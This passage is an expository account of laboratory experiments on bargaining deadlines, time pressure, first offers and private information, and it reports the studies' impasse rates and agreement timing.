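The deadline helped the proposer, but far less than theory predicts. With one responder, the deadline should lower the offer by 23 tokens. The average accepted offer fell by 1.86 tokens with the three-minute limit and by 2.82 with the one-minute limit, or 8 and 12 percent of the predicted change. The difference between the two limits was statistically significant, although theory predicts that both limits have the same effect.

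Accepted offers exclude games that ended in impasse, so they could exaggerate the proposer's gain if many attempts to exploit the deadline failed. The last column of the table includes those games and counts each impasse as zero. By this measure, proposers still earned more with a deadline, but only by about 0.6 tokens a game with three minutes and 1.1 with one minute. Responders' average fell from 11.65 tokens without a deadline to 9.16 with three minutes and 8.21 with one. Responders lost more than proposers gained because more games with a deadline ended with nothing for either side.

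### Did proposers wait on purpose?

The timing of the offers suggests that bargainers waited for the deadline. Without a deadline, 42 percent of agreements came in the first 40 seconds. With a three-minute deadline, only 15.3 percent came that early, and 75.6 percent came in the last 20 seconds. With a one-minute deadline, 87.5 percent of agreements came in the last 10 seconds. Those agreements account for about 68 percent of all one-minute games, including those that ended without a deal.

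Many pairs without a deadline took less than 40 seconds, so most pairs with three minutes probably didn't need nearly all of it to settle. The delay came mainly from the proposers, whose final offers came an average of 61 seconds later with the three-minute limit than with no limit. Responders usually accepted within a few seconds.

However, many proposers departed from the predicted strategy by making offers well before the deadline, and some responders accepted them. Gneezy and colleagues conclude that theory predicts the direction of the deadline's effect on timing and terms, but not its size.

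The result also applies more narrowly than Roth's. Only the proposer could make offers in this game, so everyone knew who stood to gain from waiting. The experiment shows that people will use a deadline strategically when the rules let only one side make the final offer. When both sides can make offers, as in Roth's experiments, they may wait for the same reason, but this experiment can't establish that.

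### Impasses under the two limits

In all 38 failures without a deadline, the proposer chose to end the game. Under a deadline, a game could also fail because the clock ran out, which happened far more often with one minute than with three. Proposers ended fewer games with one minute than with three minutes or no deadline. Gneezy and colleagues warn against treating the two kinds of failure alike, since either player may let the clock run out on purpose or just react too slowly.

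The one-minute limit produced 8 more impasses than the three-minute limit in the same number of games, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The difference between a deadline and no deadline was larger, at 7 to 9 percentage points. Still, the 450 games in each deadline condition came from 36 people playing repeatedly, so they are weaker evidence than games between 450 separate pairs would be.

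A deadline did not raise the impasse rate when there were two responders, and almost every game ended in agreement. When there was a deadline, the responder who reached the deal received about a third of the tokens. In theory, adding a second responder should hardly change the terms, but the first responder now risked losing the deal to someone else. Proposers also seemed to learn to exploit the deadline. Over the 25 games, agreements came later and offers fell to an average of 7.07 tokens in the last five.

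### When holding out for one more token pays

Some proposers ended the game, although in theory they never do, so refusing a decent offer was risky. Without a deadline, responders could safely refuse anything below 12 tokens. Proposers ended the game after only 4 of 166 refusals of 12 tokens, but after 25 of 128 refusals of 13.

If Ben has an offer of 12 tokens and plans to refuse it and accept 13, the chance that Ann ends the game is 4/166, or 2.4 percent. He can expect 0.976 × 13 = 12.69 tokens, which is more than 12, so he should hold out. If he has an offer of 13 and plans to accept 14, the chance that Ann ends the game is 25/128, or 19.5 percent. He can expect 0.805 × 14 = 11.27 tokens, so he should take the 13.

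Responders nevertheless refused 128 of the 208 offers of 13. To gain from refusing, they needed their eventual deals to average more than 16 tokens, and each further refusal added risk. The average agreement was 13.34 tokens, so probably few did that well.

The 25 failures after an offer of 13 also suggest that proposers bargained in more than one way. In 14 of them, the proposer had started lower and raised the offer to 13. In the other 11, the proposer opened with 13 and ended the game as soon as the responder refused. These proposers may have seen 13 as a fair offer and the refusal as greedy, and punished it the way responders in the ordinary ultimatum game punish low offers.

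With a deadline, proposers sometimes ended the game after responders refused lower offers than those that led to this without a deadline. When there was no deadline, proposers never ended the game after a refusal of 11 tokens, but they did so in 3 of 117 cases with the one-minute limit and 4 of 149 with the three-minute limit. With the three-minute limit, some ended it after responders refused as little as 5 tokens.

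### Shrinking sums and alternating roles

In the reverse ultimatum game, waiting cost players nothing until the deadline. *Deadline Effects in Ultimatum Bargaining* (Güth, Levati and Maciejovsky, 2001) studied what happens when waiting does cost money, in games limited to 3 or 11 rounds. The sum to be divided stayed constant in some games and shrank by a total of 10 percent between the first round and the last in others. Either the same player made every offer or the two took turns. Participants changed partners between games.

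When the sum is constant and one player makes all the offers, that player can wait for the last round and issue an ultimatum. In theory, taking turns making offers shouldn't change this, because with 3 or 11 rounds the player who makes the first offer also makes the last. If the sum shrinks, both players have a reason to settle in the first round.

The published version, *Deadline Effects in Sequential Bargaining* (2005), reports that people agreed earlier when the sum shrank over time and when they took turns proposing terms. Theory predicts the effect of the shrinking sum, and it appeared even though waiting until the deadline cost only a tenth of the money. Simple backward induction doesn't explain the effect of taking turns. Perhaps people find it easier to settle early when each has had a chance to propose terms.

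Only taking turns significantly reduced the number of impasses. A time cost can therefore make agreement come earlier without clearly making it more frequent. According to the 2001 version, time pressure also prevented impasses.

A longer turn limit can encourage people to hold out. In the *Concession Bargaining* (2018) experiments, allowing more rounds led to smaller concessions and more impasses. Extra time did not appear to have this effect in the reverse ultimatum game, where impasses were about equally common with one minute and three. But turn limits and time limits are hard to compare, because someone with one round left knows that the next offer is the last, while someone with five seconds left may not know whether there is time for another.

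### Delays that the other side does not expect

Waiting can also change how much the other side wants the deal. In *Getting a Break in Bargaining*, Preyas Desai and Pranav Jindal let people bargain over everyday products such as mugs and USB drives. Deadlines were not the main source of pressure, but the seller sometimes paused unexpectedly, for example to take a phone call. *When Waiting Pays*, a summary from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, reports that in one experiment 64 percent of people offered a fixed price bought the product, compared with 87 percent of those who bargained and had an unexpected delay.

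Bargaining without a delay gave similar results to a fixed price, and the effect of the delay disappeared when buyers knew about it in advance. Desai suggests that buyers who have waited longer than planned may conclude that they must really want the product, or may not want to waste the time they have already spent. Both explanations differ from the strategic one, in which a delay works because it leaves the other side too little time to respond.

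Sellers on eBay seem to lose sales by waiting. *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining* (Fong and Waisman, 2025) studies millions of eBay negotiations, in which each offer is valid for 48 hours. It estimates that doubling a seller's average delay lowers the chance of a sale by 4.4 percent, or 1.3 percentage points. To separate the effect of delay from that of the item or the opponent, it uses the same person's delay in an earlier, unrelated negotiation. This works only if the earlier delay affects the later sale solely through the later delay.

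Fong and Waisman suggest that buyers take a slow reply as a sign that the seller is in no hurry and will insist on a high price. eBay sellers took 5.4 hours on average to make a counteroffer, long enough for a buyer to look elsewhere, whereas the longer delay in Desai and Jindal's experiments was 90 seconds.

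## Ten minutes or ninety seconds to agree

In the reverse ultimatum game, impasses were about as common with one minute as with three. But in a Turkish experiment with free-form bargaining, 22 of 70 pairs failed to agree when they had 90 seconds, compared with 4 of 89 when they had ten minutes. Short limits can also affect people who only have to answer a single offer, though less consistently.

### Answering an ultimatum in a hurry

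Sutter, Kocher and Strauß (2003), in *Bargaining under time pressure in an experimental ultimatum game*, found that responders refused about 60 percent of offers under a tight time limit and about 20 percent under a very loose one. According to Karagözoğlu and Kocher (2015), in *Bargaining under Time Pressure*, the hurried responders refused mainly offers below an equal split, while those with more time refused mainly offers below 20 percent of the sum. The gap in refusal rates remained after Sutter and colleagues allowed for the size of the offers, so less generous offers from hurried proposers can't fully explain it. But it vanished when people played repeatedly, which suggests that inexperience contributed a lot to it.

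If hurried responders refuse more often, proposers should offer them more. Suppose Ann proposes how to split 100 dollars with Ben, who always accepts an equal split. He accepts 30 dollars 80 percent of the time when he has plenty of time, but only 40 percent of the time when he is hurried. Offering 30 then earns Ann an average of 56 dollars if Ben has time and 28 if he is hurried. An equal split always earns her 50, so she should offer that when he is hurried.

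Cappelletti, Güth and Ploner (2011), in *Being of two minds*, found that proposers offered more under time pressure. The increase was small, and statistically significant only when the sum was large. It did not seem to come from people falling back on the simple rule of an equal split. In a 2008 version of the paper, Cappelletti and colleagues attributed the higher offers to strategy rather than concern for the other player, and found that responders refused more often under time pressure. Cognitive load, another way of taxing the players' minds, appeared to affect neither side. Time pressure may therefore do more than reduce people's spare attention.

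Not every experiment has had this result. In *Fairness requires deliberation*, hurried responders accepted 27 percent of offers that gave them 20 percent of the sum, while unhurried responders accepted only 7 percent. Hurried responders took 0.73 seconds on average, compared with 3.3 seconds for unhurried responders. However, the experimenters also told the hurried group to follow their gut feelings and the unhurried group to examine all the information, so time was not the only difference between them.

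Ferguson, Maltby and colleagues (2014), in *Fast to Forgive, Slow to Retaliate*, suggest that the effect depends on how unfair the offer is. They had 204 students answer offers after an enforced wait of 1 to 15 seconds. After the shortest wait, quicker responders accepted more offers of 40 percent and fewer offers of 10 percent. Both correlations were weak, at about 0.2. The pattern also doesn't fit the other studies well, because hurried responders refused many mildly unfair offers in the 2003 experiment and accepted more of the very unfair ones in *Fairness requires deliberation*. Ferguson and colleagues also counted eight earlier studies of timing and acceptance, which had mixed results.

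A long pause can have a much larger effect. *Let me sleep on it* (Grimm and Mengel, 2010) reports an experiment in which some responders filled in a questionnaire for about ten minutes between seeing an offer and answering it. Responders who had no pause accepted none of the offers of 1 euro out of 10 and 16 percent of the offers of 2 euros. Those who had the pause accepted 66 and 75 percent. A proposer would have earned most by offering 5 euros without the pause and 1 euro with it. Each condition had only 42 responders, few of whom received such low offers, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

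A 24-hour delay reduced refusals less in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, an internet experiment by Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), than a shorter delay did in Grimm and Mengel's experiment. Responders who were offered 2 euros out of 10 refused 40 of 94 offers at first and 37 after 24 hours. When the stakes were tickets for prizes of 500 euros, refusals fell from 31 of 112 to 23. Unlike Grimm and Mengel's responders, these responders had already given an answer before they learned that they could change it, and some may have wanted to stay consistent.

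### A quiz that gives both sides a claim

Karagözoğlu and Kocher studied how a short time limit affects two people who must negotiate the terms, unlike someone answering an ultimatum, who judges only one offer. Their participants, students at Bilkent University in Ankara, played department heads who had to divide a salary budget.

Each student first took a 50-question general-knowledge quiz. The experimenters told each pair who had done better, but not by how much. They also said that the company used to pay the better performer 14,000 points and the other 7,000, out of a budget of 21,000. The two now had to divide a new budget themselves. A die roll set it at either 15,000 points, which was too little to cover both old salaries, or 27,000, which was more than enough.

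Suppose Ann did better in the quiz. She can argue for two thirds of the budget because the company has always given that share for better performance. Ben can reply that the quiz had no effect on the size of the budget, so an equal split is fair. Like many of Roth's players, they have two focal points to choose from, but Ann has also earned her claim. The first proposals were close to these two points. Better performers asked for 69 percent on average, and the others offered them about 50 percent.

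Either player could propose a division at any time, with or without a written message, or accept the other's latest proposal. If they had no deal at the deadline, they earned nothing from the bargaining. Each pair bargained once, and nobody could go home early by settling quickly. Participants earned about 40 Turkish lira on average, enough for a week of lunches at the student cafeteria.

Karagözoğlu and Kocher mainly compared a ten-minute limit with a 90-second one, but they also ran two sessions with a 45-second limit. The last two rows of the table count each impasse as zero.

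| | 600 seconds | 90 seconds | 45 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 89 | 70 | 21 |
| Impasses | 4 (4.5%) | 22 (31.4%) | 8 (38.1%) |
| Excess of first demands over the budget | 19% | 17% | 20% |
| Better performer's share, agreeing pairs only | 59% | 60% | 62% |
| Better performer's share, all pairs | 56% | 41% | 38% |
| Other player's share, all pairs | 39% | 27% | 24% |

The difference in impasse rates between the ten-minute and 90-second limits is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 90 and 45 seconds could be. With only 21 pairs, the true impasse rate at 45 seconds could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 60 percent, so the experiment can't show whether cutting the limit from 90 to 45 seconds leads to more impasses.

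The 90-second limit reduced both players' earnings by more than a quarter, even though the shares they agreed on hardly changed.

In one of Karagözoğlu and Kocher's regressions, the effect of the shorter limit on the better performer's agreed share varies with what each player considers fair. The effect is close to zero for a pair with average views, where the better performer thinks 66 percent is fair for themselves and the other player thinks the better performer should get 58 percent. This is in line with the average agreed shares of 59 and 60 percent under the two limits. The regression's coefficient of 29 percentage points for the shorter limit is the effect for a pair who both think the better performer deserves nothing.

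### The last five seconds, counted in different ways

With ten minutes, 26 of the 85 agreements (31 percent) came in the last five seconds. With 90 seconds, 24 of 48 (50 percent) did, a statistically significant increase. But these percentages exclude pairs that never agreed, and there were many more of them with the shorter limit. As a share of all pairs, last-moment deals rose only from 29 percent (26 of 89) to 34 percent (24 of 70), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

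Judging how risky those last seconds were requires comparing the number of deals made in them with the number of pairs who still needed one, which neither percentage does.

| | 600 seconds | 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs without a deal five seconds before the deadline | 30 of 89 (34%) | 46 of 70 (66%) |
| Deals in the last five seconds | 26 | 24 |
| As a share of agreements | 31% | 50% |
| As a share of all pairs | 29% | 34% |
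| As a share of pairs still without a deal | 87% | 52% |

When pairs had ninety seconds instead of ten minutes, the share still without a deal five seconds before the end was almost twice as large. Only about half of those pairs then reached a deal, compared with nearly nine in ten under the ten-minute limit. These two differences roughly offset each other, so the number of last-moment deals was similar.

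The last five seconds also make up 0.8 percent of a ten-minute limit and 5.6 percent of a 90-second one. If agreements had come at an even rate, those seconds would have held nearly seven times as large a share of them under the shorter limit. Relative to an even rate, agreements bunched more strongly under the ten-minute limit, where they came in the last five seconds at about 37 times that rate, compared with 9 times under the 90-second limit.

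If we compare the last tenth of each limit instead, 35 of the 85 agreements under the ten-minute limit (41 percent) came in the final minute, and 35 of the 48 under the 90-second limit (73 percent) came in the final nine seconds. By this measure, agreements were more bunched under the shorter limit. As a share of all pairs, the figures are 39 percent for the ten-minute limit and 50 percent for the 90-second limit. Whether short limits strengthen the deadline effect therefore depends on how researchers define the last moment and which pairs they count.

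### Enough time for offers, but not for talk

Pairs with 90 seconds had enough time to make offers, so those that failed to agree did so for another reason. They made 5.2 proposals on average, compared with 11.5 for pairs with ten minutes, which is 54 percent fewer proposals in 85 percent less time. Allowing for pairs that finished early, someone made a proposal about every 16 seconds under the short limit and every 35 seconds under the long one. Within the 90-second condition, pairs that failed made slightly more proposals than pairs that agreed, 5.6 against 5.1.

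Karagözoğlu and Kocher point instead to how people conceded. The two sides started about as far apart under both limits, and people who reached a deal gave up similar amounts. With only 90 seconds to close a similar gap, more pairs ran out of time. Suppose Ann and Ben have 100 dollars to divide, their first demands add up to 119 dollars, and each lowers their demand by 1 dollar every 20 seconds. They need a little over three minutes to agree, so they would reach a deal well within ten minutes but would still be about 10 dollars apart after 90 seconds.

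The concession figures, however, cover only pairs that reached agreement. Those that agreed within 90 seconds took 78 seconds on average, against 395 seconds for those with ten minutes. The faster pairs gave up similar amounts in about a fifth of the time, so they must have conceded much faster. The pairs that failed to agree didn't speed up enough.

Karagözoğlu and Kocher also followed the gap between the two sides' demands in the 90-second condition, including the pairs that failed.

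| 90-second pairs | Agreed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between first demands, as a share of the budget | 15% | 22% |
| Part of that gap left after 45 seconds | 90% | 99% |
| Part of that gap left at the end | 54% | 75% |

Players made nearly all their concessions in the second half. The pairs that failed to agree had conceded almost nothing before then, and at the end they were still about a sixth of the budget apart. In pairs that agreed, one player closed the remaining gap, about 8 percent of the budget, by accepting the other's offer. Karagözoğlu and Kocher suspect that some people did not foresee how hard it would be to reach a deal at the last moment.

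The written messages suggest another explanation. Pairs with ten minutes sent about 9 messages each, and pairs with 90 seconds sent fewer than 2. The shorter limit also reduced the number of messages per proposal, from almost four for every five proposals to about one for every three. People wrote about mostly similar things in both conditions, most often fairness. With 90 seconds, Ann had time to repeat that she wanted two thirds, but little time to explain why or to find out whether Ben would ever accept it. An experiment that gave people 90 seconds to agree after a long conversation could show how much the lack of time to talk mattered.

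### How much the first demands explain

If bargainers reach an impasse because they run out of time to close the gap, a wide gap should raise the chance of impasse more when time is short. Karagözoğlu and Kocher find some evidence of this. They estimate that a gap 10 percentage points wider raised the chance of impasse by about 11 percentage points when bargainers had 90 seconds, but made no difference when they had ten minutes.

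That contrast is uncertain. Only four pairs failed to agree in the ten-minute condition, too few to show how they differed from pairs that agreed. When Karagözoğlu and Kocher analysed both conditions together, the estimated difference between the conditions was about one and a half times its standard error, below the usual threshold for significance in a two-sided test.

They also trace the impasses to the quiz. Under the shorter limit, players whose scores differed more tended to disagree more about what was fair. Larger disagreements about fairness went with wider gaps between first demands, and wider gaps went with more impasses. But each link is weak. They estimate that if one player answered ten more questions correctly, the two views of a fair division would move 5 percentage points further apart. That would widen the gap between first demands by less than 2 points and raise the chance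 of impasse by about 2 points, compared with the 27-point increase under the shorter limit.

The rival claims may still have mattered, because every pair had them, even when the scores were close. Karagözoğlu and Kocher did not run a version in which the old salaries had been equal, which would have given both players the same focal point, so we can't tell how many of the 22 impasses were caused by the conflict over fairness.

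All the participants came from one university. The groups with different time limits bargained in separate sessions, and another study also used the ten-minute results. Differences between the sessions could explain part of the gap between 4.5 and 31.4 percent, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

The most important limitation is probably that each pair bargained only once. People who have never tried to settle in 90 seconds may hold out too long, lose everything, and do better next time. In the ultimatum experiment by Sutter and colleagues, repetition removed the effect of time pressure. Practice doesn't always help that much, since deadline games in the reverse ultimatum experiment often ended without agreement even though each person played 25 of them. But Karagözoğlu and Kocher themselves ask whether experienced negotiators would waste less. Their result shows how a short limit affects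 strangers on a first attempt, although pooled results from earlier studies point in the opposite direction.

### The cost of an ambitious first offer

Other research supports the idea that distant opening positions lead to impasse. Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues (2025), in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, combined 374 effects from 90 studies. Ambitious first offers brought better terms than moderate ones when the parties agreed, but led to fewer deals. The effect on deals, measured in standard deviations, was *g* = −0.42, based on 13 estimates. By a common conversion, an effect of this size would raise an impasse rate of 10 percent to about 19 percent.

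Better terms don't always make up for lost deals. They didn't for Roth's players who had the 5-dollar prize and knew both prizes. Petrowsky and colleagues note that negotiation researchers have often left out impasses when reporting the effects of first offers, which can make ambitious openings look better than they are.

Ambitious openings alone can't explain the Turkish result, since first demands were about equally far apart under both limits. They could matter more when time is short, as Karagözoğlu and Kocher propose, but the meta-analysis didn't test this because it compared offers rather than time limits. More time might also help by letting anger fade. In two further experiments with 2,121 people in total, Petrowsky and colleagues found that ambitious offers led to impasse largely because they made the other side angry. If Ben needs a few minutes to get over Ann's first demand, as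 many of Grimm and Mengel's responders seem to have done, he has time to do so under a ten-minute limit but not a 90-second one.

### When more rounds produce more impasses

In *Concession Bargaining*, two players bargained over how to divide 650 points, with a limit of either three or five rounds. Without a deal, one player would get 175 points and the other 25. In each round, both named a demand at the same time, and they had a deal if the demands added up to 650 or less. Nobody could raise a demand, and anyone who lowered one had to lower it by at least 25 points. If neither player conceded in a round, the game ended immediately in impasse. The five-round limit led to more impasses than the three-round limit.

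The 288 participants played twice under each limit, with changing partners. They reached agreement in 91 percent of the three-round games and 81 percent of the five-round games, and the reasons for failure also differed.

| Outcome | Three rounds | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 91.0% | 80.9% |
| Impasse because neither player conceded | 3.8% | 17.7% |
| Impasse because the rounds ran out | 5.2% | 1.4% |

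More rounds made pairs less likely to run out of them, but also encouraged people to hold out. With five rounds, the odds that a player would refuse to concede in a given round were about twice as high, and those who did concede gave up less. If Ann thinks she has four more chances to settle, she may stand firm now and wait for Ben to concede. If Ben reasons the same way, neither concedes and the game ends.

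In 41 percent of the three-round games and 27 percent of the five-round games, players conceded so much that their final demands added up to less than 650 points, and the remainder was lost. But this loss was small compared with the loss from an impasse. Counting each impasse as the 200 points the two players got without a deal, pairs averaged about 592 points with three rounds and 552 with five.

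The experiment also tested whether heated reactions during the bargaining affected the impasse rate. In one version players saw each other's demands, in another they learned only that they had not yet agreed, and in a third they wrote down all their demands in advance. Impasse rates did not differ significantly between the three versions. Each version had more impasses with five rounds than with three, but the increase was significant only when the data from all three were combined.

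*Concession Bargaining* attributes the conflict with the Turkish result partly to the relatively long time that Karagözoğlu and Kocher allowed and partly to its own rule that ended the game when neither player conceded. The rule is probably more important, since it caused nearly all the impasses in the five-round games. Players also had no time limit, so the three-round limit restricted how often they could move but not how long they could think. In the Turkish experiment, Ann and Ben could both repeat their demands for nine minutes and still settle in the tenth. Under the rules of *Concession Bargaining*, the game would have ended the first time neither of them conceded.

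## Ten-second bargaining when only one side knows the stakes

In the Turkish experiment, both players knew how much money they were dividing, and their rival claims to it may have caused some of the impasses. In many negotiations, only one side knows how much there is to divide. An employer, for example, knows the company's profits and gains by understating them, while the union has to guess. Economists call this private information, and it can lead to impasses even when both sides are rational, care only about money and have plenty of time.

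### Why claiming to have little must carry a risk

Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing a sum that is equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 6, and only Ann knows the amount. If they always reached a deal and evenly split whatever amount she claimed to have, she would always claim to have $1. With $6, she would give Ben 50 cents and keep $5.50. Ben can foresee this, so he has no reason to believe her even when she has only $1.

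Ben could avoid every impasse by accepting the same small payment each time. But that payment could never be more than 1 dollar, because sometimes there is no more than that. He can earn more by risking failure. Suppose he makes one final demand, and Ann pays it whenever she has enough. If he demands 1 dollar, he always gets it. If he demands 3, Ann has enough in four games out of six, so he averages 2 dollars a game, although a third of the games end in impasse. (Ann might refuse to hand over everything she has, but Ben could solve that by asking for slightly less.)

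The risk of impasse can also make Ann's claims believable. If small offers fail more often than large ones, Ann risks losing the deal by pretending to have little, and she loses most when she has a lot. Strikes may work in a similar way. A profitable company loses more from each day of a strike than a struggling one, so a company that endures a long strike is more likely to be telling the truth when it says its profits are low.

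### How often rational bargainers should agree

Camerer and colleagues used the revelation principle to calculate how often the players should reach a deal for each amount. Under this principle, any equilibrium, whatever the bargaining rules, gives the players the same expected payoffs as an arrangement in which Ann truthfully reports the amount to a mediator, who then sets Ben's payment and the chance of a deal. The predictions therefore depend on Ann having no reason to lie to the mediator, and not on who may make offers or when.

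Suppose the players split the reported amount equally whenever they agree, and that they agree in 2/5 of games when Ann reports 1 dollar and in 3/5 when she reports 2. If she has 2 dollars and says so, she keeps 1 dollar in 3/5 of games and expects 60 cents. If she pretends to have 1 dollar, she gives Ben 50 cents and keeps 1.50, but only in 2/5 of games, so she again expects 60 cents and gains nothing by lying. If reports of 1 dollar led to a deal any more often, she would lie.

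The other deal rates follow in the same way. Suppose the players always agree when Ann has 4 dollars, so she earns 2 by telling the truth. If she pretended to have 3, she would keep 2.50 from any deal, so the deal rate for 3 dollars can't be higher than 2/2.50, or 4/5. When she does have 3 dollars, she then earns 4/5 × 1.50 = 1.20 by telling the truth. If she pretended to have 2, she would keep 2 dollars from any deal, so the deal rate for 2 dollars can't be higher than 1.20/2, or 3/5.

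If the players also always agree on 5 and 6 dollars, Ben has to accept 2 dollars in those games too. If he got 2.50 out of 5, Ann would claim to have 4 and offer him 2. The players therefore can't have both equal splits and certain agreement for all the larger amounts. Camerer and colleagues consider two possible outcomes. In what they call the efficient equilibrium, the players always agree on amounts of 4 dollars or more, and Ben gets 2 dollars each time. In the equal-split equilibrium, they divide every amount equally, but only 6 dollars always leads to a deal.

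Ben's average earnings from different final demands show why the efficient equilibrium has no impasses when the amount is 4 dollars or more. Raising his demand from 1 dollar to 2 increases his average earnings from 1 dollar to 1.67, and raising it to 3 increases them to 2. A demand of 4 also earns him 2 dollars on average, and higher demands earn him less. The condition for a worthwhile impasse involves the same comparison. Impasses over 1 or 2 dollars cost less than they allow Ben to gain when the amount is larger. At 3 dollars the cost equals the gain, and from 4 dollars upwards impasses only waste money.

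The equal-split equilibrium costs Ann 50 cents a game on average, compared with the efficient one, without benefiting Ben. Counting each impasse as zero, Ann averages 1.83 dollars a game in the efficient equilibrium and 1.33 in the equal-split one, while Ben averages 1.33 in both.

### A hundred and twenty rounds

Camerer and colleagues tested these predictions with 110 people at two Californian universities. Half were informed players, who saw the amount at the start of each game, and half were uninformed. After 15 practice rounds, they played 120 rounds, keeping the same roles throughout and changing partners at random every round.

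The players bargained over how much the uninformed player would get, by clicking on a scale from 0 to 6 dollars marked in 20-cent steps. They had two seconds to choose opening positions without seeing each other's. Then they saw both positions and had ten seconds to make them match. They could move as often as they liked but couldn't send messages. If the positions stayed matched for 1.5 seconds, the players had a deal. If ten seconds passed without one, both got nothing. After each round, both learned how much had been at stake. The experimenters paid them for a random 15 percent of the rounds.

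| Amount | Predicted deal rate, efficient | Predicted deal rate, equal split | Observed deal rate | Uninformed player's average from a deal | Average loss from impasse per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.40 (2/5) | 0.29 (2/7) | 0.42 | $0.63 | $0.58 |
| $2 | 0.60 (3/5) | 0.43 (3/7) | 0.48 | $1.05 | $1.04 |
| $3 | 0.80 (4/5) | 0.57 (4/7) | 0.54 | $1.44 | $1.39 |
| $4 | 1 | 0.71 (5/7) | 0.69 | $1.77 | $1.25 |
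| $5 | 1 | 0.86 (6/7) | 0.73 | $1.93 | $1.36 |
| $6 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | $2.13 | $1.16 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.61 | $1.49 | $1.13 |

Larger amounts led to more deals, as the theory predicts. But the deal rate rose by only 8 to 9.5 percentage points for each extra dollar, compared with 14 in the equal-split equilibrium and up to 20 in the efficient one. The observed rates were close to the equal-split prediction for amounts of 2 to 4 dollars, but below both predictions for 5 and 6 dollars.

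The terms of the deals fit a mixture of the two equilibria. When the amount to be divided was 4 dollars or less, both equilibria predict an equal split, and about half of the deals were equal splits. When it was 5 or 6 dollars, 31 percent of deals gave the uninformed player 2 dollars, as the efficient equilibrium predicts, and 19 percent were equal splits.

The games over 6 dollars show most clearly that private information was not the only cause of impasse. Neither equilibrium has any impasses at that amount, yet 19 percent of those games ended without a deal. Practice helped little, and the rate was still 17 percent in the last 20 rounds. Some pairs may have been too slow to agree in time, and some uninformed players may have refused 2 dollars because they suspected the total was 6. Camerer and colleagues suggest that some uninformed players were willing to risk an impasse to get an equal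 split.

The informed players also missed some chances to gain by bluffing. When they had 3 dollars to divide, they averaged about 84 cents a game. If they had bargained like players with 1 dollar, they would have reached a deal in 42 percent of games, paying 63 cents and keeping 2.37 dollars each time, for an average of about 1 dollar a game.

When they reached a deal, informed players earned an average of $2.01 and uninformed players $1.49. If each impasse counts as zero, the averages fall to about $1.40 and $0.98 per game.

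Camerer, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to understand Bargaining Experiments*, repeated the experiment in eight sessions at National Taiwan University. One session used people who had already played all 120 rounds in an earlier session, and another multiplied the stakes by five. Overall, players reached a deal in 62 to 66 percent of games, slightly more than in California. They agreed in 44 to 56 percent of games with 1 dollar to divide and in 74 to 81 percent of games with 6 dollars, depending on the type of session. Neither experience nor higher stakes brought the results much closer to the theory.

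Every game in both experiments combined private information with a ten-second limit, so the results can't show how many impasses each caused. Longer limits did not substantially change the results in pilot tests, which suggests that lack of time was not the main problem. The ban on messages may have mattered more. In earlier experiments where both sides had private information, people who could talk or write freely reached agreement more often than theory predicts, while people limited to a single offer behaved much more as predicted.

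### From opening positions to the last two seconds

The players usually started far apart. The most common opening demand by uninformed players was $3, half of the largest possible amount, while half of the informed players' opening offers were between $0.40 and $1.40. During the ten seconds, informed players raised their offers on average and uninformed players lowered their demands. The uninformed players also seemed to learn something about the amount from the offers. Even in the Taiwanese session with experienced players, where the offers revealed the least about the amount, uninformed players' average final demands differed by about $0.60 depending on it.

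Higher opening demands probably did not benefit uninformed players. Controlling for the amount at stake, an opening demand 1 dollar higher went with a deal rate about 5 percentage points lower, but added only 3.5 cents to the uninformed player's payment when there was a deal. A deal was worth about 1.49 dollars to that player, so the higher demand cost about 7 cents a game in lost deals and gained about 2 cents in better terms. Informed players who opened 1 dollar higher ended up paying about 40 cents more.

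More than half of the deals came in the last two seconds, and players agreed sooner when the amount was larger. If exactly half had come that late, about 70 of every 100 games would still have been open with two seconds left, and only about 30 of those 70 would have ended in a deal.

The rule about matching positions partly shapes this result. In the original experiment, players had to match by 8.5 seconds to make a deal, so a deal recorded in the last two seconds began with a match between 6.5 and 8.5 seconds. The Taiwanese version also accepted a match that was in place when the ten seconds ran out, so players could agree up to the last moment. More than half of the deals still came in the last two seconds, so the original rule can't be the main reason for the late deals. But two seconds is a fifth of the game, so about a fifth of the deals would have fallen there even if deals had been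 spread evenly over the ten seconds.

### Predicting an impasse from the first few seconds

In the theory, the chance of a deal depends only on the amount. If that were true of real players, how they bargained would not help predict an impasse once the amount was known. Camerer and colleagues tested this using the record of every click.

The researchers described each game in progress by 34 features, such as the gap between the two positions, the time since either player had moved and which of them had moved first. They fitted a logistic regression to seven of the eight sessions to find which features tended to come before an impasse, using a penalty that discards features of little use, and then predicted the results of the remaining session. They repeated this with each session left out in turn, and for each of the first eight seconds of bargaining. They compared predictions from the players'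 behaviour, from the amount, and from both together.

The accuracy score is the chance that the model gave a higher risk of impasse to a randomly chosen game that ended in impasse than to a randomly chosen game that ended in a deal. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The predictions from behaviour were better than guessing at every second but always scored below 0.75, so the model would put more than a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order.

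After the first two seconds, behaviour alone predicted impasses about as well as the amount did. Combining the two was more accurate than using the amount alone, and the improvement was statistically significant from the third second onwards. In the Taiwanese games, the method predicted impasses almost as well from behaviour alone as from behaviour and the amount together.

The players' current positions were, unsurprisingly, the most useful predictors. A generous current offer made a deal more likely, and a wide gap made an impasse more likely. The opening positions still helped to predict the result late in the game, even after the model allowed for the current ones. A generous late offer was followed by a deal more often if the first offer had been low, perhaps because it looked better by comparison. Frequent moves by the informed player also predicted a deal from second 2 onwards.

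Rival focal points made failure more likely here too. Players usually reached a deal when a position equaled half of a possible amount, except when both players chose different positions of this kind, as when Ann offered 2 dollars and Ben demanded 3. Roth's players had a similar problem when one wanted equal tickets and the other wanted equal money.

Camerer and colleagues conclude that players might have avoided some impasses by bargaining differently, and that a warning during the game could help. But the model only shows which behaviour tends to come before an impasse. Ann may stop raising her offer because she has decided not to pay more, and prompting her to raise it might not produce a deal. To find out whether warnings help, researchers would have to give them in some games and not in others.

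### When failing to agree costs more

Ann and Ben got nothing if they missed the deadline. In many real negotiations, people lose less if they fail to agree. A seller can find another buyer, and a company can keep operating under an old contract.

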